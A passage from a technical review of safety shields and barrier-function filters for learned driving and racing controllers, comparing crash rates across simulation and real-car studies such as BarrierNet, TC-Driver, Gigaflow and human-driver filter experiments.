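| ABNet, combined | 0%, 100%, 7.2 | 0%, 100%, 7.5 |

Conservatism is measured in square metres, but an estimate of the disc's radius lets us convert it to a distance. The lowest value of *h* in any run was −60.6. A squared distance can't be negative, so the radius must have been at least 7.8 m. A disc this large still leaves room to pass if its centre lies to one side of the obstacle, as in the researchers' 2022 design. If the radius is 8 m, BarrierNet's −4.9 means the car came about 0.3 m inside the disc in a typical run, and ABNet's 6.1 means it stayed about 0.4 m outside.

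On normal images, BarrierNet crashed three times and the single network without a barrier crashed six times, a difference that chance would produce about half the time. BarrierNet passed the obstacle in 33% of runs, compared with 94% for the network without a barrier. In another 64% of runs, BarrierNet neither crashed nor passed the obstacle; it had learned to brake hard in front of it. BarrierNet also had more crashes per obstacle passed than the network without a barrier.

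ABNet learned to steer around the obstacle instead. It had no crashes in 100 runs, which supports a crash rate of at most about 3%. On normal images, chance would produce its advantage over the single network about once in 35 experiments. With noise, the difference between 31 crashes and none is too large to attribute to chance. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the barriers. Combining networks without barriers reduced crashes little, if at all, so ABNet's ten heads alone are unlikely to explain the improvement. But the paper doesn't include a test of ABNet without its barrier conditions, which would have settled the question.

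The safety proof can't explain the difference either, because DFB and the single BarrierNet have one too, and both crashed.

### Violations between decision times

Xiao and colleagues attribute these crashes to badly learned decay rates, which let the car break the rule between decisions. In continuous time, any positive decay rate keeps *h* from becoming negative, but a real controller checks the condition, picks a command and holds it until the next decision.

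Suppose the car-following margin is down to 1 m, the car is closing at 5 m/s, and it makes a decision every half-second. With a decay rate of 5 per second, the acceleration limit is (−5 + 5)/1.2 = 0, so the car may hold its speed. If it does, the margin is −1.5 m at the next decision. With a decay rate of 0.5 per second, the limit is −3.75 m/s², and the margin is still positive at the next decision. Both commands satisfied the condition when the controller checked it. A designer can avoid the problem by making the car decide more often, capping the decay rate, or applying the condition to the predicted margin at the next decision, as Hegde and Bouroche did.

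The noise test supports the idea that the learned rates were the problem. Noise raised BarrierNet's crashes from 3% to 23%, while crashes fell from 4% to 1% with DFB, whose rates are fixed. If noise had mainly spoiled the estimated positions, DFB should have got worse too.

But the time between decisions is probably only part of the explanation. In the worst noisy run, BarrierNet's car got almost 4 m inside an 8 m disc. At 10 m/s that takes nearly 0.4 seconds, in which the network would have made about a dozen decisions with a camera that takes 30 images a second, like the one on the researchers' own car. A high decay rate also delays braking, and the car may then be unable to satisfy the condition.

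### When no command satisfies the condition

A car with the same headway of 1.2 seconds approaches a stationary queue at 20 m/s, and its policy would hold that speed. With a decay rate of 0.5, the barrier starts to slow the car 64 m from the queue, and the required braking peaks at 4.7 m/s². With a decay rate of 2, it starts at 34 m, and the required braking peaks at 8.9 m/s². A car that can brake at only 6 m/s² can meet the second requirement for just the first quarter of a second. The optimisation then becomes infeasible, meaning that no command within the car's limits satisfies the condition, and the car hits the queue at about 4 m/s.

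*Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a controller that leaves the limits out of the optimisation to save computing time and clips the result afterwards. In the example, the optimisation would return 8.9 m/s², the car would brake at only 6 m/s², and nothing would indicate that the guarantee no longer held. Other systems, such as Hegde and Bouroche's, let the optimisation violate the condition but add a penalty for doing so.

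To measure how much this matters, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, simulated ten learned policies that drove fast and crashed often on a roundabout with 16 cars and a junction with 12. They tested each kind of shield for about 14 vehicle-hours. They counted each collision between two cars twice, and also counted touching the edge of the lane.

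| Shield | Collisions per km | Switches to full braking per 1,000 vehicle-steps | Cars reaching their exit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | – | 0.87 |
| Barrier, next step only | 0.61 | – | 0.91 |
| Best next-step barrier from earlier work | 0.25 | – | 1.12 |
| Accept the command or brake fully | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Barrier on the whole stop | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

When the barrier condition covered only the next step, every collision followed a step in which the optimisation had no feasible solution. The shield in the last row avoids this by predicting what happens if every car carries out the proposed command and then brakes to a standstill along its route. Its margin is the smallest clearance in that prediction, and the margin may shrink by at most a fixed fraction per step. Braking immediately always satisfies this condition, so the optimisation always has a solution. The second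 and last rows use the same vehicle shapes and differ only in how far ahead clearance is checked, so comparing them isolates the effect of the longer prediction.

Pek and Althoff's fail-safe plans also look ahead to a stop. The accept-or-brake shield was as safe as the barrier but switched to full braking 20 times as often, because the barrier can adjust a command slightly instead. However, *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that all such designs judge the policy's command only by what would happen if the backup manoeuvre followed it. They may therefore reject a swerve that is safe when completed, because braking halfway through would not be safe.

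The zero-collision result also depends on generous assumptions. All the cars were automated, cooperated, and shared their positions and routes without delay, and the shield predicted their motion with the same equations that the simulator used. In those equations, the wheels always grip, but with realistic tyres, steering further eventually stops making the car turn more sharply. In simulated racing, a barrier that ignored this limit was unsafe in 29% to 35% of episodes, according to *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026).

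### Crossings without traffic lights

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, tested a barrier function on a policy that directly controlled steering and acceleration. In highway-env, the car had to turn left, go straight or turn right at a four-lane crossing with ten other vehicles. Applying the barrier to every action made the car drive too cautiously, so they let the policy's command override the barrier's correction in some cases. Several value networks estimated how well each of the two commands would turn out. The car used the policy's command if enough networks rated it higher, and the share required rose with the uncertainty of their estimates. For example, if the current uncertainty was higher than in 80% of recent steps, more than 80% of the networks had to rate the policy's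 command higher.

Each version drove 200 test episodes per task. A run counts as frozen if it lasts longer than 20 seconds.

| Version | Collisions: left, straight, right | Average collisions | Average frozen | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learned policy (DSAC) | 19.5%, 23.0%, 1.5% | 14.7% | 3.0% | 84.5% |
| New policy, no barrier | 15.5%, 14.5%, 1.5% | 10.5% | 1.2% | 89.5% |
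| New policy, barrier on every action | 4.5%, 3.0%, 1.0% | 2.8% | 27.8% | 73.3% |
| New policy, barrier unless overruled | 6.0%, 5.0%, 0% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 93.2% |

Removing the barrier from the full system raised collisions from about 22 to 63 in 600 runs, far more than chance would explain. Applying the barrier to every action prevented perhaps five more collisions than the full system did, a difference that could easily be chance, but the car froze in 28% of runs and in 48% of those going straight on. Some of this freezing may have occurred because the policy wasn't trained with the constant barrier, which the researchers added after training. Some rows of results add up to more than 100%, so a frozen run can apparently also end in a success or a collision.

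The barrier worked this well even though its formulas have a serious omission: they include the car's own speed but treat everything else as stationary. If the car is waiting at the line while another approaches from the side at 8 m/s, the calculated rate of change in the margin is zero. The barrier recalculates ten times a second, so it responds once the other car is close, but by then it may not be able to do much. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that the car's steering and braking limits can also break the guarantee.

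### Barriers on full-size cars

The 2022 version of BarrierNet also drove a real Lexus on a snowy test site. For safety, nearly all the obstacles were virtual ones that software added to the camera image. Xiao and colleagues describe individual drives in which the barrier gave the car more clearance or corrected a command that would have made it hit the obstacle, but give no crash rates.

Two experiments from 2026 tested barrier functions on full-size cars at much higher speeds, with a human driver in place of the learned policy. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, a driver tried to race around an oval while a barrier function corrected the steering and drive torque. It changed the angle of the front wheels by up to 0.6 radians (34 degrees), and the car stayed on the track. In a simulation of one corner using the driver's uncorrected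 commands, the car left the road.

In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) went further and told a professional driver to try to leave the track. Their safety margin is a trained network's estimate of how close the car will come to the edge over the next 12 seconds if it is controlled as well as possible to stay on. At each step, the software checks 129 commands. Of those that keep this margin from shrinking too fast, it applies the one closest to the driver's. If none do, it switches to a learned recovery manoeuvre. The car reached 20.8 m/s and close to 1 g, and it never left the track. The barrier changed the driver's command 84% of the time, and near the edge it often steered in the opposite direction.

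The barrier relies on an estimate of the road's grip. In simulation, with a true friction coefficient of 0.92, the car stayed on the track as long as the assumed value was within about 0.1 of that. It left the track in 40% of trials when the assumed value was 0.2 too low, and in 43% when it was 0.2 too high. On a more slippery surface, overestimating grip was much more dangerous than underestimating it. With a true value of 0.72, assuming 0.92 led to failures in 73% of trials, compared with 17% when assuming 0.52. The real car drove only on dry pavement, with assumed values between 0.80 and 1.00, a range in which the simulation had predicted no failures. The researchers measured the margin from the car's centre of gravity, so the outer wheels could have been well over the line while the car still counted as on the track.

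## Racing cars at the limit of grip

The barrier that Sahin and colleagues tested on a real car depended on a good estimate of the road's grip. Most of the other controllers and shields described so far assume adequate grip, because their cars stay well within its limits or, as in highway-env, cannot skid. A racing car alone on a track has no traffic to hit, so it crashes mainly when its tyres lack the grip for the turning or braking commanded by the driver or software.

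### Why a steering command that works at 2 m/s fails at 3 m/s

A car that takes a bend of radius *r* at speed *v* needs a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r*. Its tyres can supply at most μ × *g*, where μ is the friction coefficient and *g* is 9.81 m/s².

Much racing research uses F1TENTH (also written F1/10) cars, which are a tenth the size of a full-size racing car and carry their own computer and LiDAR. A car with 33 cm between its axles that turns its front wheels by 0.4 radians (23 degrees) follows a circle with a radius of 0.78 m if its tyres don't slide. Staying on that circle takes a sideways acceleration of 5.1 m/s² at 2 m/s and 11.5 m/s² at 3 m/s. With a friction coefficient of 1.05, the tyres can supply 10.3 m/s², so the car can follow this steering command at 2 m/s but slides at 3 m/s.

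When the front tyres slide, the car runs wide of its path, even if the controller steers further. When the rear tyres slide, the tail swings out and the car may spin.

Braking and cornering share the tyres' grip. The two forces act at right angles, so a car that uses 80% of its grip for cornering has 60% left for braking (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), and a car cornering at the limit has none. Hard braking, the usual fallback in traffic, can therefore push a racing car off the track mid-bend, so a shield has to slow the car before the bend.

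### Three learned drivers on a small race car

Evans, Jordaan and Engelbrecht (2023), in *Comparing deep reinforcement learning architectures for autonomous racing*, trained three kinds of network in the F1TENTH simulator and then put them on a real car. The networks differ in what they observe, but all three output a target speed and a steering angle ten times a second. Low-level controllers carry these out, so none of the networks is direct control in the strict sense.

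The researchers compared them with a conventional system. It calculates the fastest line round the track in advance and follows it with pure pursuit, a simple rule that steers towards a point on the line a set distance ahead. The real test track was a corridor with one right-angle bend.

| Driver | Main inputs | Simulated lap on the training track | Highest speed cap at which the real car finished |
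|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory tracking | Racing line ahead | 36.1 s | 2 m/s |
| Full planning | Centre line ahead, LiDAR | 37.9 s | 4 m/s |
| End-to-end | LiDAR | 38.1 s | 5 m/s |
| Conventional | Racing line ahead | 35.5 s | 5 m/s |

The learned drivers ranked in the opposite order on the real car, and the conventional system did best or tied for best on both measures. The tests only went up to 5 m/s, so the two best drivers might have been able to go faster. *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing* (2024), a survey with its own benchmark, also found that following a precalculated line gave the fastest laps.

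On the real car, the trajectory-tracking network swerved rapidly from side to side. Evans and colleagues suspected that the cause was the delay in estimating the car's position, an estimate the end-to-end network does not need, and tested this in the simulator. With a delay of 240 milliseconds, the tracking network's path was almost three times as curved as it was without a delay, and at 320 milliseconds the network could no longer finish a lap. The delays did not change how the end-to-end network drove.

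Delay can't be the whole explanation, because the conventional system needs the same position estimate and the delay barely affected it. Pure pursuit responds gently to errors. If the car is slightly to one side of its line, doubling the distance to the point it steers towards cuts the steering angle to about a quarter. Nothing in the network's design limits its response in this way, and on the real car it often steered close to the maximum of 0.4 radians. In the example above, that angle exceeds the tyres' grip just below 3 m/s, the speed cap at which this network began to crash. Sliding may therefore have contributed, but Evans and colleagues report slip angles only for the simulator. (The slip angle is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves.)

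A pure pursuit controller can also generate the driving commands while a network adjusts them. *RLPP* (2025) describes such a system, which improved lap times and moved from the simulator to a real car without retraining.

### Drifting for reward

The choice of reward affected crashes as much as the choice of inputs did. When Evans and colleagues rewarded speed along the centre line, full planning completed about 75% of its simulated laps, end-to-end about 25% and trajectory tracking about 8%. The laps these networks finished were fast, and many of the slip angles exceeded 0.2 radians (11 degrees), which means the networks had learned to drift round parts of the track.

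The researchers describe this as exploiting the simulator. The simulator's equations, which the TC-Driver study described below prints in full, support this description. In them, the sideways force on a tyre rises in proportion to its slip angle, without limit. A real tyre's force levels off and then drops, so a drift that works in the simulator can end in a spin on the road.

The remedy was to reward the networks for choosing commands close to those of the conventional system. Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2023) had found in *High-speed Autonomous Racing using Trajectory-aided Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this reward teaches a network to slow down for corners. In the comparison, it raised lap completion to about 90% or more with the two better training algorithms, and most slip angles stayed below 0.2 radians. The conventional controller reduced crashes by guiding the training and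 never drove the learned car.

### Less friction than the controller expects

In *TC-Driver*, Ghignone, Baumann and Magno (2023) tested how three controllers perform when the tyres change. The first, a network called TC-Driver, receives the next 4 m of a planned path, LiDAR distances, and the car's position and motion. The second, an "end-to-end" network, receives the same inputs except the path. The third is model predictive control (MPC) based on equations for the car and its tyres.

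During training, the friction coefficient averaged 1.05, with a standard deviation of 0.0375. For the test, the researchers lowered the average by 0.2, more than five standard deviations, and left the MPC's equations unchanged. They also tested all three drivers on unfamiliar tracks with the normal friction, and both networks on a real car. The table shows the share of laps that ended in a crash.

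| Driver | Lower friction, familiar track | Autodrome | Catalunya | Oschersleben | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 80.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| End-to-end | 73.5% | 96.0% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| TC-Driver | 2.5% | 8.0% | 59.5% | 94.0% | 10% |

Each simulated figure comes from 200 laps and each real one from 20, so chance cannot explain the gap between the two networks on lower friction or on the real car. Both networks had the same outputs, reward and training time, and both trained with varying friction, so the path ahead seems to have made the difference. The comparison appears to rest on one trained copy of each network, but an earlier version of the study, by Ghignone, Baumann and colleagues (2022), found a similar gap with a different training track. On lower friction, the end-to-end network crashed on 95% of its laps, compared with 14% for TC-Driver and 38% for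 MPC, though each drove only 21 laps.

A conventional controller such as MPC can depend heavily on the friction value it is given. With the correct value, the MPC had no crashes in 600 laps and was much faster than TC-Driver, by 12.6 seconds a lap on Autodrome. Ghignone and colleagues chose the lower friction to make it fail, and note that an MPC that updates its tyre model while driving could cope better.

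Because of the simulator's tyre formula, this also tested altered handling more than loss of grip. With the friction coefficient lowered to 0.85, the simulated car needs a 24% larger slip angle to produce the same sideways force, but it can still produce it. On real tyres, the same change would cut the maximum cornering speed by about 10%, and a car that entered a corner above that speed would leave its line whatever the controller did. The researchers also ran tests on a real car, but they did not vary the grip.

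A designer can also discourage large slides during training. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing via Trajectory Guidance* (2026) penalises the policy when the car turns on its axis too quickly or slips at too large an angle. It holds the road's friction fixed, so it does not show whether those limits would still work on a wetter track.

### Two different "end-to-end" networks

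The two studies seem to contradict each other. The end-to-end network was the best learned driver in Evans and colleagues' real-car tests, but it crashed on every lap in Ghignone and colleagues' real-car tests.

Evans and colleagues use "end-to-end" for a network that receives only LiDAR scans and the car's speed, but the end-to-end network that Ghignone and colleagues tested also receives the car's progress along the track, its distance from a reference line and its heading relative to that line. These extra inputs depend on estimating the car's position, so they exposed the network to the errors and delays that Evans and colleagues' network avoided. TC-Driver resembles the full-planning network more than the trajectory-tracking one, because it can check the planned path against its LiDAR scans.

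The training also differed, in that only Ghignone and colleagues varied the friction, which may have made TC-Driver more tolerant of a real car's handling. Neither team tested the other's networks on its own car, so it is unknown how much each difference mattered. The results don't support a general rule that either end-to-end driving or path following transfers better.

### Everywhere the car could be in the next second

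None of these racing systems had a shield. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) added one to a simulated F1TENTH car in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*. The shield calculates a reachable set twenty times a second. This set contains every position the car could occupy over the next second if it held its current command.

The program divides the second into ten steps and draws a box around all the positions possible in each step. If time remains before its 25-millisecond deadline, it halves the length of each step and repeats the calculation, which gives more and tighter boxes. On the real car's small onboard computer, the calculation took about 10 milliseconds on average and missed the deadline less than 2% of the time.

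The shield labels a command unsafe if any box touches a wall, a cone or the predicted path of another car. A cautious fallback controller, limited to 0.3 m/s, then takes over until commands have passed the check for 1.5 seconds. The one-second horizon is about the time the car needs to stop from 1.5 m/s, the highest speed in the tests.

The researchers tested three steering controllers at a constant speed. The path follower used pure pursuit along the centre line. The gap follower, which had won an F1TENTH race in 2019, steered towards the largest open space. The camera network was trained to imitate the path follower. The researchers ran each controller without the fallback, then with it. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for tracks with cones and the second for tracks without. Each collision count is out of ten one-minute runs, and the warnings are from the runs without the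 fallback.

| Controller | Speed | Commands labelled unsafe | Runs with a collision, no fallback | Runs with a collision, fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap follower | 0.5 m/s | 11%, 10% | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |
| Gap follower | 1.0 m/s | 33%, 32% | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Gap follower | 1.5 m/s | 37%, 31% | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Path follower | 0.5 m/s | 3%, 0% | 10, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Path follower | 1.0 m/s | 60%, 49% | 9, 6 | 0, 0 |
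| Path follower | 1.5 m/s | 42%, 16% | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Camera network | 0.5 m/s | 4%, 3% | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Camera network | 1.0 m/s | 44%, 74% | 9, 10 | 2, 2 |
| Camera network | 1.5 m/s | 61%, 82% | 10, 10 | 4, 3 |

Without the fallback, the gap follower collided in only 6 of its 60 runs, compared with 34 for the path follower and 41 for the camera network. It still triggered many warnings, because the largest gap often leads close to a wall or another car and the check assumes the car will hold its steering for one second. For example, a car 30 cm from a wall and heading towards it at 1 m/s and an angle of 20 degrees would hit it in 0.88 seconds, so the check fails. But the gap follower issues a new command every 0.05 seconds, which gives it about 17 chances to turn away first.

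By contrast, the path follower stayed in the middle of the track at 0.5 m/s, where almost all its commands passed the safety check, but it hit a cone in its path or another car in all ten runs. The share of unsafe commands is therefore a poor guide to which controller will crash.

With the fallback, the number of runs with a collision fell from 81 to 22 out of 180, and the path follower no longer had any. But the gap follower collided in 10 runs instead of 6, all at the lowest speed. One possible cause is that the fallback drove more slowly than the other cars, which travelled at 0.5 m/s and could have run into it from behind. However, the fallback also did most of the driving at the higher speeds, where the gap follower had no collisions.

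More surprisingly, all 22 remaining collisions happened in the setting with fewer cars on the track. Musau and colleagues explain neither result, but they stress that they had not verified the fallback controller, so the car could crash after the safety check switched control to it.

The fallback also made the car much slower. At 1.5 m/s, only about 15% of the gap follower's commands passed the check once the fallback was active. If the fallback drove the rest of the time, the average speed was at most about 0.5 m/s. The researchers later eliminated all the collisions with a much longer horizon, but the fallback then drove even more of the time.

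This shield was used far below the limit of grip. Its equations assume that the wheels roll where they point, which is reasonable at 1.5 m/s, where even full steering in the earlier example requires less than 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration. At racing speeds the designer would have to model the tyres or allow for a wider range of possible motions, which would leave the policy less freedom. When Musau and colleagues allowed the constants in their speed equation to vary by 30%, the camera network's share of the driving fell from 80% to 45%. At 45% uncertainty, with the car also estimating its own position, the network drove 1.6% of the time.

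### A learned filter for human racing drivers

A shield for a fast car has to detect danger well before the car reaches the edge of the track. A car that can brake at no more than 12 m/s² needs 133 m to slow from 60 m/s to 20 m/s for a hairpin. If it is still travelling at 60 m/s when it is 120 m from the bend, it will run off the track, even if it has several metres of tarmac on either side at that point.

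Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, trained a network in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator, to estimate the smallest margin a car would have from then on if the best possible driver took over after a given command in a given state. The margin is the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest opponent, whichever is smaller. The network learned by trial and error over 12.8 million simulation steps. Its 133 inputs include tyre slip angles, but neither its training nor its use requires equations for the tyres. The drivers in the experiment were people rather than learned policies.

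The filter uses this estimate as the margin in a barrier function, so it corrects the driver's steering, throttle and brake gradually, 30 times a second. The researchers compared it with a last-resort filter that uses the same network but does nothing until the estimated margin reaches zero and then takes over completely.

Eighty-three people, most of whom had no racing experience, drove a BMW GT3 car around the Silverstone circuit with one opponent. They all drove for five minutes without help. For the next ten minutes, 29 had the gradual filter, 29 had the last-resort filter and 25 had no filter. The drivers did not know whether they were getting help.

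Drivers with the gradual filter had almost no failures (collisions or trips off the track). They left the track significantly less often per minute than unassisted drivers and had significantly fewer failures overall. They also collided with the opponent less often, but that difference was not statistically significant. They had slightly fewer failures than drivers with the last-resort filter, but this could be due to chance.

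The two filters differed more clearly in how they intervened. The gradual filter changed the driver's commands 30.3% of the time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but its average change was about 40% smaller. Drivers felt more in control with the gradual filter and found the ride smoother. Their lap times with it were slightly better than without help, but not significantly so.

Oh and colleagues trained and tested the filter with the same car on the same circuit, in ideal weather and without tyre wear, so the experiment does not show how well it would work with less grip. Traction control, stability control and anti-lock brakes were on for everyone. These low-level controllers limit sliding by themselves, and the filter's benefit was in addition to theirs.

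A learned policy might also be harder to protect than these human drivers, because its commands can change abruptly unless its designer limits how fast they change. People can turn a wheel or press a pedal only so fast, and Oh and colleagues expected this to make the filtered commands somewhat smoother.

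## Policies trained without a shield, and policies trained inside one

Most of the policies described so far crashed often enough without a shield for one to make a visible difference. If a policy almost never crashed, a shield would prevent few crashes, and the shield could still slow the car or brake at the wrong moment. The best evidence that a policy can crash that rarely comes from self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which copies of one policy drive all the cars in a simulation.

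### 1.6 billion km of practice

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained at Apple in a simulator called Gigaflow, which ran 38,400 small worlds at once with up to 150 road users in each. The policy drove 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The researchers estimate the cost at less than $5 per million km, which works out to under $8,000 for the whole run.

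The policy learned from rewards for reaching waypoints and keeping to its lane, and from penalties for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh acceleration. It used no recordings of human drivers. The simulator randomized the size of most of these rewards and penalties for each road user, so some drove recklessly and the rest had to cope with them. Up to 10% of the cars also braked sharply at random moments, and up to 5% occasionally could not see other vehicles. The first highway network of Prebet and colleagues had no such training before its hard-braking test.

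Most driving is uneventful, even in this traffic, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues discarded the roughly 80% of training samples that would hardly have changed the network. In a smaller test run, a policy trained on all the samples levelled off at a substantially lower CARLA score.

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, used far less computing power. They trained on one graphics processor for 24 hours, which gave about six years of driving. Their best-known result comes from training on 10,000 nine-second traffic scenes that Waymo recorded. Each simulated car had to reach the place where the human driver ended up, without colliding or leaving the road. The researchers wanted reliable simulated traffic for testing other vehicles, so they did not aim to put this policy in a real car.

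Both policies receive a list of objects instead of camera images, so neither has to detect pedestrians itself. The Gigaflow policy gets the position, size, heading and velocity of the 20 nearest road users, along with points on the map, and the other policy gets similar data within 50 m. Not having to detect objects is a large advantage, as BarrierNet's far lower crash rate with true obstacle positions showed.

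### Limits in the simulated car

The Gigaflow policy controls the car through jerk, picking one of 12 actions every 0.3 seconds in training. Each action combines a forward jerk of −15, −4, 0 or 4 m/s³ with a sideways jerk of −4, 0 or 4 m/s³. The vehicle model adds the resulting change to the car's current acceleration. If the policy picks the hardest braking at a steady speed, the car reaches −4.5 m/s² at the first decision and the limit of −5 m/s² at the second. Positive acceleration builds up more gradually, by about 1.2 m/s² per decision.

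If the car is accelerating when the policy decides to brake, the first decision only brings the acceleration to zero, because the model stops it there whenever its sign would change. At 15 m/s, the car travels about 4.5 m further before it starts to brake. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues added the rule because it made waiting in place and steady driving easier to learn.

The model also caps sideways acceleration at 4 m/s², well below the limit of ordinary tyres. At 15 m/s, a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase can therefore turn its front wheels by no more than about 3 degrees. The guard for TFv6 has a similar steering rule. These limits ignore traffic, so they are not a shield, but they prevent skids and violent swerves even before the policy has learned anything. They probably applied in the outside benchmarks too, since the researchers ran Gigaflow step by step alongside each one.

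The policy of Cornelisse and colleagues controls the car directly. Ten times a second, it picks one of seven accelerations, from −4 to 4 m/s², and one of 13 steering-wheel angles, from half a turn left to half a turn right. The researchers describe no limit on how fast these commands may change, so the car can apparently go from full acceleration to full braking in a tenth of a second, which no real car can do. The policy's low crash rate therefore owes less to smoothing than Gigaflow's does, and more to unrealistically quick responses.

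### From 17.5 years to 20 hours between crashes

In Gigaflow itself, the trained policy averaged 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. An incident was any collision or departure from the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km for San Francisco.

The conditions favoured the policy. All 50 cars in each world used it, with settings that put safety first. The smallest road user was 2 m long and 1.5 m wide, so there were no pedestrians or cyclists. The test removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion and made each car appear 10 cm larger on every side to its own policy, which added a small safety margin. Judging by the distance and time, the cars averaged only about 20 km/h. But the simulator counted every touch, while police records leave out many minor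 crashes.

Other simulators give a better idea of how the policy copes with unfamiliar traffic. Waymax replays Waymo's recordings, with the other cars following a version of the Intelligent Driver Model. In 44,097 scenarios of eight seconds each, the policy had 187 collisions (0.42%), and it left the road in 0.43% of scenarios. The researchers watched every collision and blamed 104 on the behaviour of other cars, such as swerving into the policy's car, and 78 on scenarios that began with a collision already under way. They considered the other five avoidable and the policy's fault.

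The scenarios total 98 hours of driving, so the policy caused about one avoidable collision every 20 hours, compared with one incident in 17.5 years when driving among copies of itself. The recordings contain errors and may include more close encounters than ordinary driving, but the difference is large enough to show that the 17.5-year figure depends heavily on the other traffic.

Those five collisions are also the strongest argument against adding a shield. Even a perfect shield could have prevented only one collision in about 8,800 scenarios, and a shield that caused extra collisions at that rate would cancel the benefit. In one of the five, the policy was trying to escape a car approaching fast from behind, and braking would have made matters worse. But the argument depends on the researchers' judgement of their own policy's mistakes, and none of these tests included a shield.

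In nuPlan, another simulator based on real recordings, the policy collided in 15 of 1,118 scenarios, and the researchers judged it at fault in none of them. In CARLA, it completed 97% to 99% of the route distance. It had no vehicle collisions on one set of routes and 0.07 and 0.08 per km on the other two, or about one every 13 km. The CARLA test was not entirely new territory, because the policy had trained in Gigaflow on distorted versions of CARLA's maps.

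Cornelisse and colleagues tested their policy on 10,000 new scenes in the simulator it had trained in. On average, 0.44% of the cars in a scene collided and 0.31% left the road. Many of the cars in these scenes started next to their goals and hardly had to move. Excluding them, the rates were 0.5% and 0.6%, or roughly one crash per half-hour of driving. Imitation-based traffic models collide in 5% to 6% of scenes, but Cornelisse's agents had an easier task, with no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and cars that vanished once they reached their goals.

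The researchers also altered 13 scenes so that the goals lay behind the cars, which almost never happened in training. The collision rate rose from zero to 10%, and only 53.5% of the cars reached their goals. After 15 minutes of further training on the same 13 scenes, every car reached its goal. That is fast, but the policy was tested on the scenes it had just trained on, so the result doesn't show that it can turn round safely elsewhere.

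### A smaller Gigaflow in Tartu

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt at the University of Tartu to build a system like Gigaflow for eventual use on the city's roads. The better of its two policies trained on 57 years of driving and had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's. In Waymax, it collided in 2.20% of scenarios, five times as often as Gigaflow's policy.

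In CARLA, it hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow's policy, but its driving score was 17 to 29, compared with 92 to 99. Much of the difference came from red lights and stop signs. In 16% of the red-light violations the researchers inspected, the car had moved into the oncoming lane to avoid the stop line, because the training penalty applied only to the line across its own lane. A shield that checks only for collisions would allow this whenever the oncoming lane was free.

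The vehicle model also let the agents take sharp bends at impossible speeds until the researchers limited the tyres' grip. They also had to multiply each car's steering and acceleration by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1 in training. Without this variation, the policies steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

A short-horizon check could have prevented some of the Waymax failures. In about eight of the 56 that the researchers examined, the policy's car hit another car that had braked ahead of it or beside it. A gap rule such as RSS covers the cars ahead. But about 11 failures began with a vehicle appearing directly in front of the policy's car or overlapping it, and no shield could have prevented those.

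Self-play can also produce conventions that work only among copies of the same policy. The Tartu team staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one encounter. A human on the main road would expect the other car to wait. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues describe such conventions as effective but alien, and add a little human driving data to counter them. *SPACeR* (2025) addresses the same problem by rewarding agents for behaviour that is likely under a model of human traffic.

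### Cameras and real trucks

Several groups have tried to close the gaps between Gigaflow and real traffic. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that Gigaflow used only synthetic maps and gave all road users the same kind of motion, so its pedestrians moved like very small cars. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together, each with their own kind of motion. *Pictura* (Yin et al., 2026) trains agents on camera-like views instead of object lists.

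*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis et al., 2026) uses self-play to train a driving network that works from real camera images. The researchers first train a teacher by self-play on object positions. They then train a second network on simple rendered images to predict the path the teacher would drive, and finally retrain only its image-processing part on real pictures. An LQR controller follows the predicted path, whereas Gigaflow used no low-level controller.

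In HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, the best version completed 50.1% of its routes' length on average. This was the highest figure in the comparison, and the network had never learned from a human driver's path. The gap between 50% and Gigaflow's 97% or more means that Gigaflow's near-absence of crashes is weak evidence of how safely a car would drive using cameras. The gap doesn't measure how much using cameras lowers performance, because HUGSIM is a different test from CARLA.

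PlusAI (2026), a company that develops self-driving trucks, trains its planner with self-play and still keeps a shield. The planner proposes several paths, and a separate layer called Guardrails checks them for collisions before the truck follows one. The company does not report crash rates with and without this layer.

Another reason to keep a shield is that a policy can pass a crash test and still be unsafe in some situations. Verification found such situations for the retrained highway network of Prebet and colleagues, even though it had passed its crash test. A similar search would be far harder for Gigaflow's driving network, which has 3 million parameters, than it was for that tiny network, and a shield avoids the need for it.

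### Rewards for proposals that the car never carried out

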